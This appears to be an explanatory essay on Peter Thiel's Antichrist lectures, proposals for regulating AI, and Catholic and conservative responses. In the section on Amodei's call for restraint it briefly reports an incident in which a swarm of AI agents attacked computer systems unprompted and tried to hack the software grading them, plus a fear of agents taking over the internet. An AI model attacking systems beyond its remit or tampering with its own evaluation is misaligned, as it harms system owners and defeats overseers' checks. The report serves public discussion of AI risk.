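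AI is a minor topic in Bostrom's article. He mentions it, along with biological weapons, drone swarms and other technologies, as something that might one day give an advantage to whichever state struck first. He doubts that surveillance of citizens would help much against that danger, and suspects it might make conflict between states worse. The case for making everyone wear a camera applies to weapons that almost anyone could make, so it would apply to AI only if dangerous systems became cheap enough to build at home.

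### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who builds a machine much more intelligent than people will lose control of it, whatever they intended. In his view, reserving the technology for a trusted company or government wouldn't help, because they would lose control of it too.

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal appeared in *TIME* in March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every advanced chip. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy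 it by airstrike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

Yudkowsky has held to the idea since. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes his 2025 call in *The Atlantic* to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. The article also reports that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2005. A year later, the two men helped set up an annual conference on the subject.

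In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares proposed more specific monitoring. They would gather powerful chips in places where observers from several treaty powers could monitor their use. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful AI methods.

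MIRI researchers turned this into a draft international agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, well below what outside analysts think OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 required. They would keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in declared facilities, open to inspection, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems. Members could take increasingly severe measures against a violator and, as a last resort, disable its facilities by force.

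This plan is drastic, but it would rely on separate states rather than a world government. States would negotiate the agreement, inspect one another and carry out the threats, including the threat to bomb another country's data centre. The plan also wouldn't stop all science. In the *TIME* essay, Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, though he was ready to drop it if it complicated the agreement. The ban on publishing research best fits Thiel's description, since it would make some scientific papers illegal.

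Inspectors could enforce the plan without monitoring keystrokes, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large clusters of them use a great deal of electricity. But MIRI's researchers acknowledge that new methods could make their agreement less effective. If engineers learned to train dangerous systems on fewer chips, the members would have to lower the threshold and supervise more and more people. How much freedom people would lose under the plan depends largely on how far this supervision would have to extend, which is a technical question.

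Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), who have no stake in Thiel's theology, make a related complaint in *The Stories We Govern By*. They write that people who worry about existential risk "push for centralised control", and that prominent figures among them favour government by experts over wider democratic debate. The paper compares one programmatic text from each of three camps in the AI debate. In MIRI's text, *The Problem*, they found a call for a coordinated international response to halt or strictly regulate AI, and the recurring idea of an "off switch".

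Oldenburg and Papyshev are just as critical of the opposite camp, which they judge by a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He wants AI to develop as fast as possible and, in their reading, often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Technology investors were therefore already using "Luddite" as an insult when Thiel made it part of his picture of the Antichrist. One text per camp is a narrow basis for judging a whole movement, as the two scholars partly recognise when they call their work a snapshot. But their criticism of the safety camp does fit MIRI, which wants a few governments to control a technology that competing companies now develop.

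### A call for restraint from the developers

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable so that safety work can keep up. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023 because, he explained, the systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

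Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. There had also been an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the software that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

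He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
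3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hopes to gain a year or two without giving up the American lead in AI. A plan to protect one country's lead assumes that the country will continue to have rivals, so it would be an odd first step towards a world without rival powers. A few months earlier, after one of Anthropic's models showed how seriously AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, Amodei had called for government action, writing that the world needed to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus".

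Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, both supported the September call to slow AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported on the 12th in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Neither promised to sign a treaty or accept a regulator. But now that the heads of three large AI developers say they favour some restraint, it is harder to present restraint as the cause of people who hate technology. Tuddenham observes that Thiel's position increasingly sets him apart from the people building the technology.

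In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Like Thiel, Karpf distrusts whoever would control the speed of AI, but his worry is about the companies, and he sees this as a reason for rules that they don't write themselves.

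### A ladder of proposals

The proposals differ greatly in who would enforce them. They can be roughly ranked by how much power they would give to someone outside the country where a developer works.

| Rung | Example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic disclosure law | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | One US state |
| Regional law with fines | The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission, for general-purpose models |
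| Voluntary international compact | The Manchester Compact, which Britain proposed in November 2026 | Nobody beyond the governments that join |
| Enforced treaty | MIRI's draft agreement of 2025 | The member states, against one another and outsiders |
| World government | None | A single authority above all states |

California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The European law is stronger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law already applies across borders, since American companies must follow it if they want European customers. They can avoid it by giving up the European market, which is the kind of escape that Thiel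 says a one-world state would make impossible.

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced the plan for a Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will pursue the idea when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A government that broke the agreement would face little penalty beyond some damage to its reputation.

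Most people in this debate support measures well short of the most far-reaching proposal. Amodei starts with checks inside companies and goes no further than a negotiated agreement with authoritarian states, somewhere between the compact and the treaty. Altman and Musk endorsed his call to slow down, which doesn't commit them to any particular proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares support the enforced treaty.

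Bostrom is harder to place. Most of his practical suggestions belong on the lower rungs, but his general argument gives what he calls a considerable reason for the powers at the top. The institution he has in mind could be narrower than a full world government, because it would need authority only over disputes that could devastate civilisation. But he also says that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a single dominant superpower would do if it could impose its will in an emergency. He never says that anyone should set up such an authority. None of these people advocates the top rung, though Bostrom comes closest by explaining what might justify it. Whether the lower rungs tend to lead to the top one is a separate question about how institutions behave once they exist.

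### Replies to Thiel

Thiel was criticising Bostrom and Yudkowsky before the Antichrist lectures made the quarrel famous. One early answer came from Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk and wrote a *Vox* article about what Thiel gets wrong on the subject after Thiel spoke at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in 2023. The article's title, *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*, which a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge also uses, states the disagreement fairly. People can protect themselves from many dangers by moving house or buying from someone else, but this does not work when one developer's mistake could kill everyone, so somebody has to make rules for all developers. Thiel accepts much of this in the third step of his own argument, but objects to where it leads.

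Some effective altruists answer Thiel with his own favourite verse, in which Paul warns about people who say "peace and safety". Safety campaigners see themselves as giving a similar warning, and to them Thiel sounds more like the people who say that all is well.

Safety writers concede a good deal about the danger of concentrated power, which Thiel says everyone neglects. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom gives no mechanism for keeping a global government loyal to its purpose, and that a disloyal one would find its surveillance very useful for staying in power. A reader replied that the essay treats Bostrom's ideas as a cure for everything, which he never claimed, and that he would agree that totalitarianism poses "astronomical risks". Other effective altruists complain that in interviews Bostrom gave ready-made surveillance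 much more prominence than his caveats.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, makes many of the same arguments as Thiel in secular terms in her 2025 essay *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*. She warns that popular safety proposals can lead towards central control. She still wants the risks under control, and looks for ways to do this that leave room for competition and experiment.

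Bostrom himself had considered the danger of building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it switched off. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admitted that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use the system. One safeguard would be a system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each of them only the information they need. He gave no estimate of how likely this was to work.

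Bostrom also argues that governments that wait until disaster is close may build something much worse in a panic, so a careful project in calm times could make totalitarianism less likely overall. On this argument, Thiel's own claim that frightened people give up their freedom too easily is a reason to agree on limited rules early. That depends on the early rules staying limited, which Thiel doubts.

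The two sides also disagree about how much AI matters. Thiel has suggested that it matters only about as much as the internet of the 1990s. If so, a treaty under which inspectors count chips and governments forbid research is far out of proportion to the danger. Yudkowsky would accept such a treaty because he expects machines that nobody could control. Amodei came to support a slowdown, though not a ban, when he saw what the systems of 2026 could do.

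## The Catholic case for regulating AI and Thiel's attack on Pope Leo XIV

The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, wants limits on AI mainly because of what people might do to one another with it, while Yudkowsky and Amodei want them largely because of what the AI itself might do. The Church's case doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence, and most of it would still hold if Thiel were right that AI matters only about as much as the internet.

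Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, spoke about AI within days of his election in May 2025. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In that encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, Leo XIII rejected socialism and defended private property, but also held that employers owed workers a living wage and that the state had to protect the poor.

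According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released it ten days later. Its Latin title means "magnificent humanity", and its stated subject is safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

### What the Church wants, and why

Constantin (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* that Leo used his first encyclical to call on world leaders to regulate AI. Hale (2026) writes in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* that Leo wants governments to set binding limits, above all on the battlefield. Hale is partisan, since he writes a newsletter devoted to supporting the pope, but Thiel's complaint also assumes that Leo wants real restrictions.

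Leo often uses the word "disarm", as in his call to "disarm" AI. In May 2025 he asked journalists to disarm communication, meaning to rid it of prejudice, hatred and aggression. In that wider sense, disarming AI would mean keeping it from becoming a means of domination, with weapons the most obvious example. Pope Francis had already told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should choose to take a human life. A machine cannot weigh the value of a life or answer for taking one, so a person must make the decision.

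An army that followed this limit and kept a person in charge of every strike might lose to one that didn't, because an enemy can jam a weapon's link to its human operator.

The Vatican had explained its general reasons in *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025. The note starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image, and says a person's worth does not depend on skills, intelligence or success. It follows that a machine cannot lower anyone's worth by outperforming them, and that an employer or a government may not treat people as worthless because software can do what they do.

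The other main ground is the common good, which in Catholic teaching means the social conditions that allow individuals and communities to flourish. A profitable, legal technology can still fail this test. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reports that Leo used the phrase in December 2025, when he urged people to "pause and reflect" on how AI might affect children.

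*Antiqua et Nova* notes that some AI researchers fear autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival, and it says this danger deserves serious attention. But it gives far more space to work, education, health care, truth and personal relationships, so on AI at least, the Vatican does not talk constantly about Armageddon as Thiel's Antichrist does.

The Catholic case for regulation also shares part of Thiel's fear of concentrated power. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, warns that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI and could manipulate public opinion for their own benefit. In this view, regulation is partly a check on power that already exists. Thiel fears that regulation would create a new power, which might be harder to check than any company.

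### What popes have said about world authority

Popes have gone further than the AI safety advocates Thiel names in calling for international institutions. In his message for 1 January 2024, Francis asked for a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI. John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that some problems were too large for nation states and needed a worldwide public authority. Benedict XVI repeated this argument in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), calling for a "true world political authority" with the power to enforce its decisions.

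Thiel's accusation therefore has a better basis in Catholic teaching than in anything Yudkowsky has written. But this is awkward for Thiel, because Benedict is the recent pope he most admires. And the popes were writing about war, poverty, finance and the environment, not proposing a world government for AI.

They also attached conditions. The most important is subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, when fascist and communist governments were absorbing organizations from trade unions to youth clubs. Benedict applied it to global governance, which he warned could otherwise produce "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". He wanted authority spread over several levels and bound by law. John XXIII insisted that nations set up any such authority by agreement, not by force.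 Francis added in 2020 that a world authority need not be a person.

So the Catholic position has included a warning about world tyranny for years. But subsidiarity may not be a strong enough safeguard against it. The principle would keep most decisions about AI, such as how a school or a hospital uses it, away from any global body. But it also lets higher authorities act where lower ones can't, and a danger that crosses every border is such a case, as Thiel objected when Robinson raised the principle. For the few gravest dangers, law and consent would have to provide the safeguards against tyranny, and there is much less in Catholic teaching about how to hold a world authority to its promises once it has the means to break them.

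### Four days in Rome

Thiel took his lectures to Rome two months before the encyclical appeared. They began on 15 March 2026 and were due to last four days. Lamb reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel’s secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate* that the press could not attend, the location was secret, and the Vatican and the pope were treating the event with caution.

According to Bove, two organisations arranged it: the Cluny Institute, which is part of the Catholic University of America in Washington, and the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, which has ties to the Italian far right. In its press release, the association warned of "more or less hidden" forces intent on destroying what was left of the West, and praised Thiel for his courage in discussing them. The association is named after a 19th-century priest and philosopher who wanted the states of Italy to unite under the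 presidency of the pope, whereas Thiel fears the fusion of church and state.

The National Catholic Reporter, an independent American newspaper, reports that the two Catholic universities first associated with the lectures denied any official involvement after a public outcry. They were the Catholic University of America and the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas in Rome, usually called the Angelicum, where Leo earned his doctorate in canon law.

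The universities' denials of official involvement show only that they did not want to be named as sponsors. They do not refute the lecture, and an institute on campus could still have taken part. Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, goes further, describing both the Angelicum and Leo as having distanced themselves from Thiel's interpretation of Christianity.

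Thiel wrote four months later that he had not gone to Rome "to try to be more Catholic than the pope", but that even as a Protestant he hoped to be more Catholic than the average Catholic.

Italian members of parliament also responded to the lectures, attacking Thiel's "scandalous ideas" and demanding to know more about their government's dealings with Palantir. The demand about Palantir had little to do with theology and would have been just as reasonable if Thiel had lectured on another subject.

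The sharpest attack in the Catholic press came from *Avvenire*, the newspaper of the Italian bishops' conference. In the passages that Bove quotes, its writer made three charges:

- Thiel does not believe that humanity can be redeemed.
- He would replace democracy and the rule of law with a "superplutocracy", an elite that would monitor people in order to protect them from the Antichrist.
- His description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress".

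The last charge is the fairest, at least against the Luddite version of the theory. The other two go beyond what Thiel is known to have said. He believes there is a narrow path between Antichrist and Armageddon, which is hardly despair, and he has declined to offer any plan of resistance, let alone one for rule by the rich. *Avvenire* could cite Palantir as evidence of his conduct, but in his lectures he describes universal monitoring as a mark of the Antichrist's rule rather than a defence against it.

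### Benanti's American heresy

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised both Francis and Leo on technology, answered Thiel at greater length. His essay appeared in the Paris journal *Le Grand Continent* on 14 March, the day before the lectures began, under a title that means "American heresy: must we burn Peter Thiel?" *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026), published by the American religion site Patheos, wondered whether the second half was a joke. The question is a French convention, which Yuin Labs' *Termites* traces to Simone de Beauvoir, who asked whether one must burn the Marquis de Sade and answered by reading him closely. Using it signals that the writer intends to take a dangerous thinker seriously.

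Benanti takes Thiel seriously. He calls him "above all a political theologian" working in the heart of Silicon Valley, and credits him with understanding before many others where power lies in a digital age. He sees Thiel's ideas as a "radicalization" of things the West already values, including the individual, technical progress and competition.

In canon law, a heretic is a baptised person who obstinately denies a truth of the faith. Catholic writers also use "heresy" more loosely, for a true idea exaggerated until it crowds out the truths that should balance it. Benanti's argument fits this looser meaning. The Church accepts freedom, invention and even competition, but it objects to treating them as the highest goods, because then nobody can refuse a technology on behalf of the weak, and a person's value comes to depend on winning.

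Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, an article on a Catholic website, presents the essay as a reply to the deeper question of whether a Christian can accept the culture growing up around Thiel. According to the article, that culture looks forward to technology overcoming the biological and social limits of human beings, and Vance is immersed in it too. Catholics don't regard every limit as sacred; they run hospitals, for example. But they believe that people are creatures who depend on God and on one another, and that engineers cannot deliver salvation.

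Benanti's essay explains Thiel's values better than it answers his warning. Thiel could overrate competition and still be right that frightened people might accept a world tyranny. Someone could also agree with Thiel about the world state and reject nearly everything else he believes. The theologian and Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro has criticised Thiel's theology too, but for how Thiel reads his sources.

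### Thiel's advice to Vance

Thiel's quarrel with Leo began before Thiel's visit to Rome, over Vice-President JD Vance. Vance became a Catholic in 2019, and in his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, he credits Thiel with an important part in his return to religion. Thiel also employed Vance and gave $15 million to a group that supported his Senate campaign.

In his 2025 San Francisco lectures, Thiel worried that Vance was too close to the pope. Hale (2025), in *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, adds that Thiel said in a leaked recording that he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and just pray for him. Hale's account is less reliable on what Thiel thinks Leo is. According to the title, Thiel suggested that Leo is a tool of the Antichrist, but the article says Thiel named him as a possible form of the Antichrist himself. There is less evidence that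 Thiel made either accusation than that he named Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Vance and Leo were not especially close. In February 2025, when Leo was still a cardinal, his social media account shared an article saying that Vance was wrong about whom Christians should love first.

Thiel's advice rests on his fear of a single authority over church and state. A vice-president who took instructions from a pope might be a step in that direction. But the Church claims the right to advise Catholic politicians on morals, which falls short of governing through them. A donor with strong religious views can also influence a politician. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's influence on Catholics such as Vance "ought to inspire more concern than Thiel's own thought".

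Vance has not publicly taken either side. Hale wrote in late September 2026 that Vance had said nothing about any of Thiel's attacks on Leo. When the memoir came out, he called Thiel "a very unorthodox Christian" with whom he sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't.

### "Working for the Chinese Communists"

After the encyclical, Thiel made a different kind of charge against Leo. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, he said, to laughter from the audience, that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists". Walters (2026) quoted those words in the headline of CNN's report, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, and made clear that Thiel was accusing Leo of serving Beijing inadvertently.

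Thiel argued that the encyclical could slow only the United States in its race with China to develop AI, because American policymakers might listen to the pope and Chinese leaders would not.

Thiel repeated the argument on a podcast with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. The episode came out on 24 September, the day the company gave Thiel an award in Berlin. He now said he was not calling Leo an agent of the communists, but that the pope was "at least acting as a useful idiot" for their party. The phrase is a Cold War insult for someone who serves a cause without understanding it. According to Hale, Thiel paused before using it to admit that "maybe it was too harsh". Tuddenham reports that by the Nashville lectures that autumn, Thiel was accusing Leo of exploiting the unpopularity of AI.

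Thiel's view of the pope's influence is well founded. About one in five American adults is Catholic, and so is the vice-president. The Chinese Communist Party is officially atheist and supervises the Catholic churches it permits. Since 2018 it has had an agreement with the Vatican that gives the Party a say in choosing bishops.

His premise that Beijing would ignore any limits is harder to judge. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, though officials use them largely to control the systems' output. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that Xi Jinping advocated global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai, and that influential Catholic observers disagree about whether he was sincere. The speech doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is slightly behind has an interest in slowing the leader. Still, Beijing has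 at least opened a conversation that Thiel treats as pointless.

The race is close enough for his worry to be reasonable. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the leading Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public. A year's pause in the United States alone could well put China in front. David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, suggested to the National Catholic Reporter that the Chinese were already ahead and that this was what really offended Thiel, but the best Chinese models were still behind.

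But the effect depends largely on the rule. A duty to report accidents or protect children would barely slow American developers, while a cap on training would slow them a lot, and a ban on autonomous weapons might cause an army to lose a battle. Thiel, who told Döpfner that the letter was an "anti-AI encyclical", expects it to lead to heavy rules in the United States and among its allies, and does not distinguish the less burdensome rules from the more burdensome ones. Amodei also wants to keep the American lead, yet he supports pacing, so concern about China doesn't rule out all restraint.

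The argument is also too broad if it depends only on effect, not intention, because any American who asks for a burdensome limit on AI, for whatever reason, would be working for Beijing. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, recognised the mentality of a country at war, in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy".

### Whether the two arguments fit together

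Less than two weeks after his Aspen remark, Thiel published a second case against global regulation in "The Pope and the Antichrist," a *First Things* essay written with Sam Wolfe. As Fortune describes it, the essay presents the Antichrist as a kindly technocrat who appeals to existential risk and harmonizes the world's regulations.

The China argument and the Antichrist argument concern opposite dangers. In the first, international control of AI fails because only willing countries obey the limits, so the least scrupulous country wins. In the second, control succeeds too well because a power that rules the whole world enforces the limits on everybody.

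This doesn't make the two arguments contradictory. Thiel could present them as a dilemma in which an attempt at worldwide limits leads to one of two terrible outcomes, a Chinese victory or a world state. But the more confident he is that China won't accept limits, the less reason he has to fear a regime that covers the whole world. If he thought there was a 10% chance that China would ever submit to effective limits, the China argument would apply in nine cases out of ten, and the Antichrist argument in at most one.

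One could join the two arguments by saying that a victorious China would itself become the one-world state. This would fit Thiel's view that anti-communism held the Antichrist back during the Cold War. But the tyrant would then come to power by building the best AI, not as a Luddite who stops science. The same reasoning would also count against an American victory, since Thiel regards the United States as another natural candidate for the Antichrist. If a lead in AI is enough to rule the world, racing for that lead is a poor way to keep the world divided among rivals.

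The dilemma also leaves out agreements that bind each side only as long as the other complies. Under such an agreement, the United States would not have to slow down alone, and both countries would remain independent and able to withdraw. It might be impossible to negotiate or verify, but a pope who asks all governments for binding limits is not asking any one of them to act first.

### Silence from the Vatican

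The Vatican has not answered Thiel directly. Constantin reports that it did not respond when Politico and Business Insider asked about the "useful idiot" remark. The Vatican has continued its campaign on AI and set up an association called AI4Peace. Benanti's essay is the closest to a reply from Leo's circle, but he signed it as a scholar, and it came out before both the encyclical and the remarks about China.

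Some readers have looked for an answer in a speech that Leo gave in San Marino on 22 August 2026. He praised Thomas More, the English statesman who was executed for refusing to put his king above his conscience. Leo then condemned political and economic projects that "arise in the name of freedom" but are "enslaved to idols and power". Harici's *Five minutes to doomsday* quotes these words at the start of an article about Thiel. They could describe Thiel's politics as Benanti sees them, but they name nobody and could also describe many other projects.

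Thiel has engaged just as little with Leo's reasoning. Hale notes that Thiel did not dispute any sentence of the encyclical in the Berlin interview. His objection was about who would obey it, which does not settle whether the pope is right about what governments should do.

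## How the American religious right has received the argument

While the Vatican kept quiet, Thiel looked for allies among American conservatives. The religious right, a loose alliance of conservative Christians that has mostly backed Republicans since the late 1970s, should be receptive to him because its preachers were warning of a one-world government decades before he did. But many of its members also distrust new technology and the rich men who sell it, and Thiel asks them to drop that distrust while remaining suspicious of world government.

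### Thiel's defenders

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years, offers the warmest defence. He writes as a Jewish American, so his case doesn't depend on Christian belief about the end of history.

Lonsdale begins with Thiel's early bets on Facebook, Trump, Vance and SpaceX, the last made when no private space venture had succeeded. Lonsdale thinks people should keep an open mind when such a man concentrates this hard on a subject. A reader commenting on the essay asked why an early stake in Facebook should qualify anyone to predict the end of the world. Thiel's record is a fair reason to listen to him, but it is weak evidence that he is right, because a venture capitalist can misjudge most companies and still get rich from the few that succeed.

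Lonsdale also argues that people need a starting model to think about unfamiliar problems, drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that intuitions are blind without concepts. Someone learning a complicated game starts with a crude strategy, which is better than none, and improves it by playing. Lonsdale treats the Antichrist as a starting model of this kind, one that helps leaders imagine how a state promising total safety might take over the world. But a player finds out quickly when a strategy fails. No one has yet faced such a state, so it is hard to see what result would lead anyone to correct the model.

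Lonsdale is more convincing when he explains why world empire troubles religious readers. In the book of Daniel, the fourth beast is a kingdom that devours the whole earth. Christians believe that only Christ should rule the whole earth, and Lonsdale says that Jews look to their covenants with God, so both have reason to see an earthly ruler of the whole world as a usurper.

Lonsdale shares Thiel's view that America could turn from restrainer into Antichrist, but he is more even-handed about nationalism. He thinks European leaders went too far in rejecting nationalism after 1945, and that the nationalist reaction could also go too far. These views are compatible with supporting a law on AI testing.

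*First Things*, an American journal of religion and politics read by conservative Catholics, Protestants and Jews, has given Thiel his most prestigious platform, publishing both essays he wrote with Sam Wolfe. The editor, R. R. Reno, talks with Thiel about the first, "Voyages to the End of the World" (November 2025), in the magazine's podcast episode *Where Is the Antichrist?*. That essay was the magazine's second most popular article of the year, according to *Corrupting the Katechon*, a critique of Thiel by the theologian Farrow. Its popularity is better evidence of curiosity than of agreement, since critics such as Farrow read it too. Reno's invitation shows only that he thought the argument deserved a serious conversation.

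The most useful sympathetic reading appeared in *The Catholic Herald*, a British publication. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology*, supplies a mechanism that Thiel himself tends to leave implicit:

1. People always feel a pull towards putting all power in one place.
2. New technology creates new kinds of power, which no existing ruler yet controls.
3. Continual invention therefore keeps the world divided among rivals.
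4. If fear stops invention, nothing renews the division, and a world state forms.

On this reading, technical progress is the restrainer, and each age needs a new restrainer. Films about murderous machines are self-fulfilling prophecies because they scare people out of making the inventions that would have kept them free. Mulgrave finds this a broad view of technology but "not a silly one".

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which holds when an invention gives power to newcomers but fails when the strongest state or company gets the invention first and uses it to shut the others out.

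Mulgrave has his own reservations about Thiel, who wants a world of several powers but also wants the West to dominate it. He suspects this reflects an old Anglo-American habit of trusting the balance of power most when one's own side is strongest. He also notes that Thiel cares little for nature as a moral guide or for Thomism, the philosophy derived from Thomas Aquinas on which much Catholic moral teaching depends. A Catholic who accepted Thiel's whole position would have to give up a good deal.

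### Interest without agreement

Other conservative Catholics welcome the subject without endorsing the conclusion. In *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?*, an article for the conservative Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Ventureyra (2026) connects Thiel's lectures with a wider revival of interest in demons and exorcism, which has put exorcists on some of the largest podcasts in the country. He admits that his question is bizarre to ask about a technology investor, especially one associated with military AI and surveillance.

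Ventureyra thinks Thiel sees what other technology billionaires miss, that the deepest conflicts of the age are spiritual and concern what people worship and what they will surrender out of fear. He praises Thiel for asking such questions and does not mock his answers, but leaves readers free to reject them. This kind of respect for Thiel is common among religious conservatives, who are glad that a powerful man takes their religious concepts seriously, but it does not commit them to any view on AI treaties.

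The essayist at Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation founded by Bishop Robert Barron, endorses neither the fear that AI will destroy humanity nor Thiel's fear of the people who believe it will. He suggests that perhaps nobody is the Antichrist, since so many famous men suspected of it have turned out not to be. He recalls a scene in *War and Peace* in which Pierre Bezukhov is delighted after adjusting the arithmetic until the letters of his own name add up to 666.

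The essayist's worry about technology is a growing contempt for the body, which he sees in people replacing face-to-face company with screens and hoping to upload their minds to computers. He thinks people can be "anti-human without summoning the antichrist". This view removes the reason for treating AI as a sign of the end, whichever side one suspects. It also lets Catholics judge a rule about AI by what it does for human beings, as Leo asks them to.

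Thiel's occupation has repeatedly bothered conservative writers. In a second article published the same day as Mulgrave's, The Catholic Herald (2026) pointed out that Thiel himself works in AI, transhumanism and surveillance, the central subjects of the warnings. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits. Damian Thompson, writing in the conservative British weekly *The Spectator*, called Thiel "a poster boy for the sinister global elite", in a passage that The Nerd Reich reprints. Thompson reminded readers that the beast of Revelation controls buying and selling, and that Thiel made his fortune from a payments company.

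Thompson also objects that excitement about the Antichrist, whoever encourages it, has tended to lead to outbreaks of antisemitism. Medieval Christians commonly expected the Antichrist to be a Jew, and modern conspiracy theories about a secret world government often cast Jews as its leaders. Thiel's argument doesn't mention Jews, and Lonsdale, who is Jewish, defends it, but listeners could still add antisemitic ideas of their own.

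### Four Mondays in Nashville

Thiel made his most direct approach to American Protestants in autumn 2026. His parents were evangelicals, according to The Advocate, and he considers himself a Christian but not a Catholic. Nashville is a sensible place to look for Protestant allies because the Southern Baptist Convention has long been based there and the city is a centre of Christian publishing and music.

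The Pamphleteer, a local publication that calls itself Nashville's "alt-daily", organised the series with a group called Meriwether Academy rather than a church. The event page, The Pamphleteer's *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, offered all four evenings, on 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October, for $100. Each consisted of an hour's lecture and an hour of discussion. The page introduced Thiel as a "venture capitalist and philosopher" and described the event as off the record. The organisers disclosed the location, the Masonic Grand Lodge of Tennessee, only shortly before each lecture. It was an odd place to court conservative Protestants, because many of them think a Christian should not be a Freemason.

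Motycka reported that hundreds of people came to the first lecture (*Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*) and that the second also drew a large crowd (*Thiel Becomes Nashville's Edgiest Pastor*, 2026). Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, describes an audience of mostly white men, with relatively few women and the best-dressed people in roped-off seats at the front. On the first night, guards took away notebooks, pens, make-up and Bibles, but Motycka's newspaper, the *Nashville Scene*, had several full recordings and transcripts less than an hour after the lecture ended.

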